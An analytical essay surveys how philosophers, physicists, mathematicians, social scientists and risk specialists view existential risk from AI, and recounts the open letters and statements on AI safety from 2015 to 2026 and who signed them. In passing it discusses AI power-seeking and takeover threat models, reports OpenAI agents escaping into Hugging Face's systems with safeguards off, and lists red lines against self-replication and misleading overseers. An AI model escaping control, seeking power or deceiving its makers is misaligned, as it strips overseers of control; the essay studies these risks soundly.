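|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, acts and outperforms them at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
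| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These figures multiply to about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The table makes it easy for readers to see where they disagree. Thorstad, for example, thinks Carlsmith gives too little support for the claim that capable systems would seek power at all. The table's weakness is that small changes compound. Someone who raised each of the first five figures by a tenth of its value would get about 8% instead of 5%.

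Other philosophers thought the question was confused. John Searle, reviewing *Superintelligence* in 2014, argued that computers manipulate symbols without having beliefs or desires, so they cannot have a motive to harm anyone. This is close to LeCun's point about the desire to dominate, and the same reply applies. A program can pursue a goal without having desires in Searle's sense, as a chess program does when it takes its opponent's queen.

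### Physicists

Physicists were prominent among the early signatories largely because they organised much of the signing. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with Anthony Aguirre, another cosmologist, and others. The institute later ran several of the best-known open letters. The astronomer Martin Rees had helped to found the Cambridge centre for existential risk in 2012. People who collect signatures start with those they know, and Tegmark knew Frank Wilczek, who shared the 2004 Nobel prize in physics and joined the institute's advisory board. John Mather, who shared the 2006 prize for measuring the radiation left over from the Big Bang, signed the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence.

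They also had intellectual reasons for their interest. In the spring of 2014, Tegmark, Wilczek, Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell argued in a newspaper article that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. To a physicist, this nearly settles whether superintelligence is possible. But physics gives no date for it, and no reason to think that anyone would lose control of it. The four wrote that the world was treating AI as if a superior alien civilisation had sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, and people had replied that they would leave the lights on.

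Physicists also had a precedent in the atomic bomb, which some of its builders spent the rest of their lives trying to control. Still, the views of a few laureates and cosmologists are poor evidence of what most physicists believe. David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has argued that a real AGI would be a person, and inherently no more dangerous than other people.

### Mathematicians

Mathematicians published two texts about AI within a week in September 2026, and only one was about existential risk. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, wrote the more famous one, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026).

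Mathematicians had been uneasy for months. In June the International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which more than 150 professors backed. They warned governments not to believe the hype about AI's mathematical ability, according to Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), and they listed warfare and mass surveillance among AI's potential harms. In the week of the medallists' declaration, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize.

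The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to how companies went about it. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sign that somebody had found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Now companies were treating the problems as benchmarks and rushing to announce answers without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. The medallists feared that human understanding would decline even as more problems were solved.

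The medallists used "misalignment" differently from AI safety researchers, to mean that AI companies and mathematicians want different things. They extended the point beyond mathematics, to a "general threat to intellectual work" and to issues that all of humanity might face, but the issue they described was forgetting what the work was for. They never mentioned extinction or machines escaping control. They wrote that the outcome would depend largely on "the humans in control of this new technology", which assumes that humans will be in control, and people worried about existential risk doubt that.

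An existential risk has to be permanent and severe, and the medallists claimed neither, though mathematics may be an early case of humanity gradually losing its power as machines take over one kind of intellectual work after another. Some supporters of the declaration reject talk of extinction. Truthout's opinion piece *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026) praised the declaration for focusing on companies' conduct, and argued that stories of AI destroying humanity let those companies avoid responsibility for what they build.

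The mathematicians who objected to the declaration were not arguing about extinction either. Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis. He explained in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that the signatories ranked understanding above solving problems, while many good mathematicians, including him, are driven mainly by the wish to solve them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thought the declaration's objections would "not age well", because mathematicians had already learned to accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for one person to absorb. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures by then, but they should not be counted as warnings about extinction.

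The other text is a letter to Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, from 42 mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members. They wrote to him on 16 September, five days after the medallists' declaration. Ben Green of Oxford announced the letter in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. Tao signed the medallists' declaration and supports this letter, but he could not sign it because he had worked with AI companies. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* begins with an assurance that no signatory has any significant involvement with such companies.

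The signatories argued from what they had seen in mathematics. They said the best models were working at the level of top human mathematicians in many areas and might well become superhuman soon. They thought it "highly likely" that the same systems were comparably strong in cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and the development of biological and chemical agents, so they no longer believed that former company employees' warnings of extinction were hype. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* reported that they asked the Royal Society to convey this to government and the media, and that their number had grown to almost 200.

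These mathematicians are good witnesses to the speed of AI progress because they can judge a proof for themselves and had no product to sell. Progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about other fields, because a computer can check a proof, which gives a model quick and reliable feedback to learn from. Breaking into a computer offers similar feedback, but growing a pathogen is slow and needs a laboratory. The case for existential risk also depends on both how capable AI becomes and whether people could control it.

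Leading British mathematicians, including three Fields medallists, met at the Royal Society in the autumn because they feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their systems' discoveries behind paywalls. The meeting ended without a joint statement, according to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026).

### Social scientists and "normal technology"

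Social scientists have mostly studied how AI affects work, inequality and government, and many of them distrust long-range forecasts, with some reason. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about twenty years, and found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts often did worse than simple statistical rules.

The London team that surveyed AI researchers in 2024 described them as seeing AI as "normal technology". The phrase comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay, draws heavily on the history and economics of innovation. It distinguishes between inventing a method, making products with it, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity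 for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors instead of one big steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly too, which would give people time to notice problems and write rules.

They also doubt that control is a new kind of problem. Engineers already limit what a dangerous machine can do by restricting its access, monitoring it and building in fail-safes, none of which requires outthinking the machine. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for instance against hacking, than restrict who may have powerful models, because restrictions concentrate power in a few companies.

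They argued in 2024 that no government should base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid. Nobody has a record of past AI extinctions or a tested theory of them, so any estimate is a personal judgement expressed as a number.

This is a serious criticism of the numbers, but a government that ignores them still has to make a judgement, because doing nothing treats the risk as small. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it should choose policies that help no matter who is right about the risk. Stronger cyber defences meet that test, but the policy people disagree about, a limit on training more powerful systems, does not.

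The argument from slow adoption has a larger gap. Hospitals may take decades to adopt AI, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it is ready, and one careless user might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The *AI 2027* forecasters, who described a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, raised a similar objection. In a joint article in late 2025, the two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. That leaves them disagreeing mainly about when, or whether, it will arrive.

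Both sides can cite the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Truthout points out that OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test and had not used routine monitoring that could have prevented the incident. Ordinary precautions might therefore have been enough, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but OpenAI, one of the leading companies, had not taken them.

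### Specialists in other catastrophes

People who study nuclear war, pandemics or climate change tend to ask exactly how AI would kill everyone. In 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation tried to answer that question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate, looking for a scenario in which AI clearly could cause extinction.

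Even a full nuclear exchange would probably leave survivors. A pathogen would have to be extraordinarily lethal and also reach isolated communities. Producing enormous quantities of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could in principle make the planet uninhabitable, but it would take a large industrial effort that others might notice. In every case the AI would need to intend extinction, control physical systems, deceive people for a long time and keep running after they were gone. The three concluded that this would be immensely difficult but that they couldn't rule it out. They were studying extinction, though, and permanent disempowerment would not require killing everyone.

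Nuclear and biology experts give lower odds of extinction from the dangers they study than AI experts give for AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median nuclear expert put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, the median biology expert gave 1% for engineered pathogens, and the median AI expert gave 3% for AI. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on short-range questions, gave much lower estimates for all three, including 0.38% for AI. The experts had chosen to work on the dangers they were rating, which may have raised their estimates.

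The same institute now runs a regular panel of experts that includes economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists. It reports their forecasts as one group, so its figures don't show whether economists are less worried than the others. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, a threshold far short of extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimate for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

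| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same experts gave a risk five times as high for this century when they assumed fast progress. Much of the disagreement between disciplines may therefore come from how fast each expects AI to improve. An economist who predicts a small rise in productivity, for example, is in effect assuming slow progress. The forecasters also disagreed about what would happen along the way. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

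## The open letters of 2015 to 2023 and who signed them

Two American non-profits organised the four best-known public statements about advanced AI between 2015 and 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre co-founded, was responsible for three of them, and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which Dan Hendrycks directs, was responsible for the fourth. The first was mild enough for Oren Etzioni to sign. In March 2023 the institute asked companies to stop training their strongest models, and two months later the heads of three of those companies signed the Center's one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

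| Statement | Released | What signatories asked for | Signatures (date of count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter | January 2015 | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | 11,251 (May 2026) |
| Asilomar AI Principles | 2017 | Shared principles for developing AI | 5,720 (May 2026) |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 (August 2026) |
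| Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | More than 350 (30 May 2023) |

The first two counts come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*, an index where people can still add their names, so the counts include people who signed years after the letters came out. The index also lists 34,378 signatures on another 2015 letter, against autonomous weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. Those signatures don't count as warnings about existential risk.

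### The 2015 letter on research priorities

The institute circulated its first letter at a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015 and published it on 12 January with more than 150 names. In four paragraphs, the signatories wrote that AI could bring huge benefits and that researchers should study how to get them while avoiding "potential pitfalls".

A twelve-page document attached to the letter listed the research they had in mind. One section divided the problem of making AI reliable into four parts. Verification means checking that engineers have built a system correctly, and validity means checking that they have built the right system. Security is protection against deliberate manipulation. Control is the ability to fix a system after finding out it was the wrong one. Wiener's bottle factory would pass verification, because it does exactly what its owner programmed, but it would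 fail on validity, and the owner loses control by noticing too late.

The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig, Bart Selman and the founders of DeepMind. Tegmark wanted common ground between those who saw superintelligence as an existential risk and those, like Etzioni, who thought one-sided media coverage was giving the field a bad name. The letter's wording made this possible. Losing control of a superintelligence came up only near the end of the attached document, in a passage that drew on Eric Horvitz, chair of the sceptical Asilomar panel of 2009.

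A signature on this letter is therefore weak evidence of whether somebody feared extinction, and a missing name is even weaker evidence. Hawking and Musk, the two most famous signatories, both sat on the scientific advisory board of the institute that organised the letter, and Musk gave the institute $10 million that year, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*.

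### The Asilomar principles

In 2017 the institute held a second conference, whose participants drew up the Asilomar AI Principles. The principles were more explicit about very capable systems than the 2015 letter. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes two of them. One is that people should avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI can become, and the other is that superintelligence should be developed only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity.

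Leaders of AI laboratories were among those who agreed to the principles. Agreeing required little of them at the time, because the principles set no date and nobody had a system to which the passages on superintelligence applied. In March 2023 the institute tried to hold them to their agreement. Its newsletter (Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*) pointed out that many of the scientists who had signed now worked at the largest AI companies. The pause letter quoted another of the principles, that people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and its signatories wrote that this was not happening.

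### How organisers draft a statement and check the names

Most people who sign an open letter first see it when somebody asks them to sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, and the other signatories had no part in it. Hundreds of professors would probably never agree on a text if they all edited it. But without a chance to edit, each has to accept or refuse the whole letter, including any sentences they would have cut.

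Organisers approach well-known people first. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) explains that the institute personally contacted leading researchers and people in the industry weeks before it published the pause letter, and that hundreds signed. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students who wrote the study for a course, thought the experts' names gave the letter the credibility that made it famous. Strangers who come across a letter have little else to judge it by, so the early names matter far more than those added after thousands have signed.

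After that, the organiser usually gives journalists the text under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, and opens a form where anyone can sign. Somebody shared the pause letter on social media before its embargo ended, and pranksters began filling in the form with other people's names. The list briefly included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, so he appeared to be asking his own company to stop work. Aguirre confirmed to Pirate Wires, for its article *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake. Vice also found false entries for Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

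The Future of Life Institute stopped displaying new names until its staff could check them. It now describes two levels of checking on its website. Every published signature goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. For a "verified" signature, the institute has also been in direct contact with the person or found a public declaration that they signed. The Center for AI Safety avoided the same embarrassment two months after the institute's letter by confirming its signatories through email or personal contact.

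These checks show that a real person signed, but not that the person knows anything about AI or agrees with every line. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed early signatories of the pause letter and found several who disagreed with much of it.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, but became public on 28 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. They said governments should impose a pause if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly.

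During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write common safety rules, and outside auditors would oversee them. Systems that followed the rules would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on other kinds of AI could continue. The letter's many requests to policymakers included new regulators, tracking of large collections of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

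The institute took part of its argument from OpenAI, which had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to have independent reviews before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased computing power. The institute replied in the letter, "We agree. That point is now."

The letter's central demand, a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", was less precise than it looked. When people asked what the phrase meant, the institute suggested limiting the amount of computation used in training. But OpenAI had withheld technical details of GPT-4, as Akhil noted in the newsletter, so a rival laboratory could not have known exactly where the limit lay. Altman complained in April that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" and said an earlier version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was already training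 GPT-5. A government could have demanded the missing figures, but their absence gave companies an easy objection.

The letter also covered many dangers and cited several sources, which gave people more reasons to sign than a shorter text would have, but also more to dispute. Its signatories asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, or "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The text does not use the word "extinction". The footnotes cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Carlsmith's report and a well-known paper on the present harms of language models. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote that paper, publicly objected to how the institute had used it.

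Besides Bengio and Russell, the best-known signatories were Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Selman signed, as did the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist John Hopfield and Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who has long criticised the methods behind language models. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed, though he said he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea.

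The absentees mattered more than the signatories because they included the people who could have carried out the pause. Vice reported that nobody from OpenAI had signed, though some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate" how to make AI safer, but did not commit the company to anything. Geoffrey Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not sign, and neither did LeCun or Gates. Unlike most critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

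### How many people signed the pause letter

On 31 March 2023, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signatures, while the institute's newsletter reported more than 30,000. Both counts were probably right. The institute was still collecting signatures but had stopped displaying new ones, so a journalist who looked at the published list would have seen only a small part of the total.

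The later disagreement, over whether the letter had about 30,000 or 50,000 signatures, probably has a similar cause. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that it had gained more than 50,000 in under two months, but gave no source. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, still wrote "more than 30,000" a year after the letter came out, and the institute's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. An organiser has no obvious reason to understate its support. The larger number most likely counts everyone who filled in the form, including duplicates, jokes and people who never confirmed their email address.

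Even the organiser's count has changed. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* has a copy of the page from February 2026 that shows 33,705 signatures, almost 1,900 more than the page showed in August. The institute may have removed names in a later check. "Over 30,000" is safe for any date since the end of March 2023, but "over 50,000" is best avoided.

The institute also counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among the signatories. The chief executives were probably a less prominent group than their title suggests, because it also applies to the founder of a company with two employees. Professors of all subjects made up about 5% of the total.

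### The Statement on AI Risk

David Krueger, then at Cambridge, suggested replacing the usual letter with one sentence that more people could agree on. The Center for AI Safety released the 22-word statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", along with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

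In a short introduction to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety explained that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A professor who worried about extinction in 2022 might have had a dozen equally worried colleagues and still kept quiet because none of them had spoken up. A public list with Hinton at the top changes what each of them can assume about the others. If stigma was one reason for silence in universities, publishing such a list was a sensible way to reduce it, and could work without any new argument about AI.

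More than 350 people had signed at release, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also highlighted three Turing Award winners among the signatories, as well as people who wrote standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning.

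LeCun was the obvious absentee, since Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the award with him, both signed. No leaders of Meta, his employer, signed either. The Decoder noted that Marcus was also missing, although he had signed the pause letter and had just asked the US Senate for more AI regulation. So the May list was not simply the March list plus people who had been put off by the demand for a pause.

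### The signatories by group

The Center divides the people on its list into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Of the first 50 names, 29 are in the first group and 21 in the second. The scientists include Hassabis, Amodei and ten other company employees, so grouping the same 50 people by where they worked shows more clearly how many came from companies.

| Group | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
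| Company leaders and researchers | 21 | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Eric Horvitz |
| Academic AI researchers | 15 | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song |
| Academics from other fields | 7 | Alan Robock (climate), Laurence Tribe (law) |
| Politicians, policy specialists and philanthropists | 5 | Ted Lieu, Bill Gates, Angela Kane |
| AI researchers at associations and non-profits | 2 | Dan Hendrycks, Albert Efimov |

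The Center put famous people near the top of the list, so the table exaggerates the companies' share of all signatories. More than 100 AI professors had signed by the day of release, between a quarter and a third of the total. The page has changed since then. It now describes two signatories as co-founders of xAI, which Musk announced that July, and lists a fourth Turing Award winner, Joseph Sifakis.

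The AI professors' signatures are the most informative to an outsider, since they understand the technology and most had no company to promote. Four of the 15 academic AI researchers in the table worked at Chinese institutions, so the concern was not confined to the West. Horvitz and Selman, who had led the 2009 panel that found such worries exaggerated, both signed. But a list of names cannot show how common an opinion is, and nobody outside the Center knows how many professors it asked or how many declined or ignored the message. The AI Impacts surveys, which have known response rates, however low, are much better evidence of the share of researchers who think extinction is a serious possibility.

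Of the 21 company signatories, 14 worked at OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They knew more than most professors about what the newest models could do. They also had commercial reasons both for and against signing, since a company might gain from making its product sound powerful but lose if customers or regulators became alarmed. It was unusual for the heads of competing companies to say together that the technology they were building might contribute to human extinction.

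Signatories from other fields could vouch for the sentence's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Robock is a climate scientist, Kane was the United Nations' high representative for disarmament, and others studied pandemics. They had no special knowledge of AI, but one might expect them to have objected if they thought the comparison belittled the dangers they worked on. Philosophers also signed, including David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer. The signatures of politicians and other public figures, such as Congressman Lieu and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, add little evidence about the risk itself, but they helped make it a respectable subject.

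### What the single sentence gained and lost

The Center later said that it had meant its statement to establish a consensus about the risks, whereas the pause letter had called for a specific policy within a clear time (Center for AI Safety). It succeeded, judging by who signed. Hinton, Norvig, Gates and the three company heads had not signed the letter in March, but they signed the statement in May. Professors were a larger share of the statement's signatories than of the letter's, but there were far fewer of them. The institute had counted 1,500 professors from all subjects among the letter's signatories within days. It did not say how many of them worked on AI, so these figures don't show which text more AI professors signed.

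A short text is also harder to misreport. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), in Fortune, printed the whole statement in one sentence, whereas journalists in March had to choose which of the pause letter's many demands and fears to quote.

The main change between March and May was that signing no longer committed a company to anything. That, rather than brevity, is probably what won over the companies. DeepMind's founders had signed the 2015 letter with its twelve-page attachment, which asked for research they were happy to see. Altman would presumably have refused even a six-word sentence asking him to stop training new models. Other things had also changed by May; Hinton, for example, had left Google and was free to speak.

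The sentence was also vague about the danger. It gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% can both honestly sign it. Yudkowsky, whose estimate is close to the higher figure, told Fast Company that it "sounds true" whether the problem is more or less under control or AGI will kill everyone by default. "That's a tent large enough to include me," he wrote. The sentence also doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so a signatory could be thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus rather than a machine that escapes control. And it leaves out permanent disempowerment, the other kind of existential risk.

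Above all, the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk lacked a concrete demand. "Global priority" could mean a treaty, a research budget or a few speeches, and the statement does not specify who should do the mitigating. In the press release, Hendrycks called for international cooperation on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war, but the others had signed only the statement. A year after the pause letter, Aguirre could report that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. Nobody could check compliance with the Statement on AI Risk in the same way, because a company could train a larger model the day after signing without violating it.

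## Statements since late 2023 and warnings from inside AI companies

Most public statements after the Statement on AI Risk included a concrete demand. A group of scientists called for companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for the means to slow down their own industry.

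The demands have risen and fallen in strength. Signatories asked for research in 2015, for a pause in March 2023, and two months later only for AI risk to be treated as a "global priority". By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute was collecting names for a prohibition, yet the employees who spoke up in 2026 asked for less than the pause letter had. The two groups were mostly different people. An engineer at OpenAI who calls for a ban on superintelligence risks more than a professor does, because she is asking her employer to give up its main goal.

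| Statement | Released | What supporters asked for | Dangers named | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing extreme AI risks | May 2024 | A third of AI research budgets for safety, and rules that tighten as AI improves | Loss of control, extinction, misuse | 25 co-authors |
| A Right to Warn | June 2024 | Freedom for employees to voice concerns | From inequality to extinction | 13 |
| Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | From engineered pandemics to unemployment | More than 200 people at launch |
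| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions are met | From lost jobs and freedoms to extinction | 134,015 (June 2026) |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | AI that serves people and does not replace them | Replacement of people, concentrated power | 42 organisations |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | International tools for slowing AI development | AI that people cannot understand or control | 1,324 (August 2026) |

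Several of these texts mention extinction alongside unemployment or disinformation, so a signature does not show which danger the signatory had in mind.

### Scientists from China and the West

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues circulated a draft of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal *Science* published in May 2024. The 25 co-authors included Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of them the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, which could lead to human extinction.

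"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, which fits ETO's count of about 2%, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. It also called for governments to pass rules that would take effect automatically once AI reached certain capabilities, and relax if progress slowed. This is a clever way around the argument about when advanced AI will arrive. Yann LeCun, who expects human-level AI to take a long time, should have little objection to a rule that he thinks won't apply for decades. But somebody would still have to choose the thresholds and build tests good enough to show when a system had crossed one.

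Co-authoring a paper is better evidence of a person's opinion than signing a statement, because co-authors can change the text and are responsible for all of it. But the paper was a policy argument and reported no new experiment that might have persuaded a sceptic.

Yao, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua, convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The first took place in England in October 2023, and later ones in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on five things that no AI system should do:

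- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things

These limits are more precise than anything in the 2023 statements, but their wording leaves gaps. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did little economic damage, so they may not have broken the limit on cyberattacks. Companies that use AI to build better AI can also claim to be within the limits by saying that a person approved each step.

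The Chinese participants are the most important part of the dialogues because a common objection to any slowdown is that China would not join one. Some of the country's best-known computer scientists took part and publicly endorsed limits that would also bind Chinese companies. However, they could not speak for their government, and researchers who attend such meetings probably already care about the subject.

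### "A Right to Warn" and the contracts behind it

Employees of AI companies had more relevant knowledge than professors, but some had signed away the right to criticise their employer. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed.

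Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Piper's article, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, and it released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic admitted that July that some of its severance agreements had contained similar language, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised concerns about safety.

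Before May 2024, the silence of former OpenAI employees was therefore poor evidence that they had nothing to say. Outsiders couldn't take the agreement into account because it was secret. Nobody can know how many people would have spoken without it, since some must have left with no complaint.

Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. They asked companies to commit to ending agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, setting up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and to regulators, letting employees discuss risks openly as long as they protect trade secrets, and not retaliating against people who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and building a dangerous AI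 system was usually legal.

Of the letter's 13 signatories, seven were former OpenAI employees, four still worked there, and two came from Google DeepMind, though The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* described them all as former OpenAI employees. Six withheld their names, including all four current OpenAI employees. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. It mentioned extinction as one possible result of losing control of AI, but someone who worried only about bias or disinformation could have supported all four commitments it asked for.

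### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

Two statements in autumn 2025 were aimed at governments. The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the first, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, on 22 September, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations in New York. More than 200 people, including Hinton and Bengio, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do and how to enforce these limits. The deadline made it possible to check whether governments had complied, which had been impossible with the earlier call to make AI risk a "global priority". But the signatories left it to governments to decide where the lines should be, and disagreements between governments are the main obstacle to such an agreement.

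A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan also had "strong public buy-in". The institute's index of letters incorrectly dates the statement 22 September, the day of the red-lines announcement.

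About 700 people had signed at launch, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao, as well as people from outside science such as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. By June 2026 the institute counted 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as on the pause letter. Most of the later signatories were members of the public, so the total is evidence of popular support but only weak evidence of expert opinion.

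The pause in the 2023 letter would have ended after six months unless somebody extended it, whereas the prohibition would last until there was both a broad consensus on safety and public "buy-in". Either could take decades. AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk that a consensus seems far off, and the signatories did not explain how anyone would measure it. They also did not say whether "buy-in" meant a referendum, a vote in parliament or a good result in an opinion poll. Someone who thinks the danger is grave may see the lack of an end date as an advantage, because the burden of proof falls on the companies.

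A ban on superintelligence is also hard to apply because companies train one model after another, each somewhat better than the last, and may not know beforehand which of them will outperform people at everything. The pause letter's limit of "more powerful than GPT-4" was imprecise, but it referred to a model that existed. To enforce the 2025 prohibition, a government would have to choose a limit below superintelligence and ban work beyond it.

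### Statements about jobs, power and war

The Future of Life Institute organised or supported several of the other recent statements that are easy to mistake for warnings about extinction. In October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in calling for three American policies against both current and future harms from AI. In February 2024 it worked with The Elders, a group of former world leaders, on a letter that listed "ungoverned AI" as a threat to humanity's existence alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. That letter has 2,672 signatures on the institute's index, about 2% of the number on the superintelligence statement.

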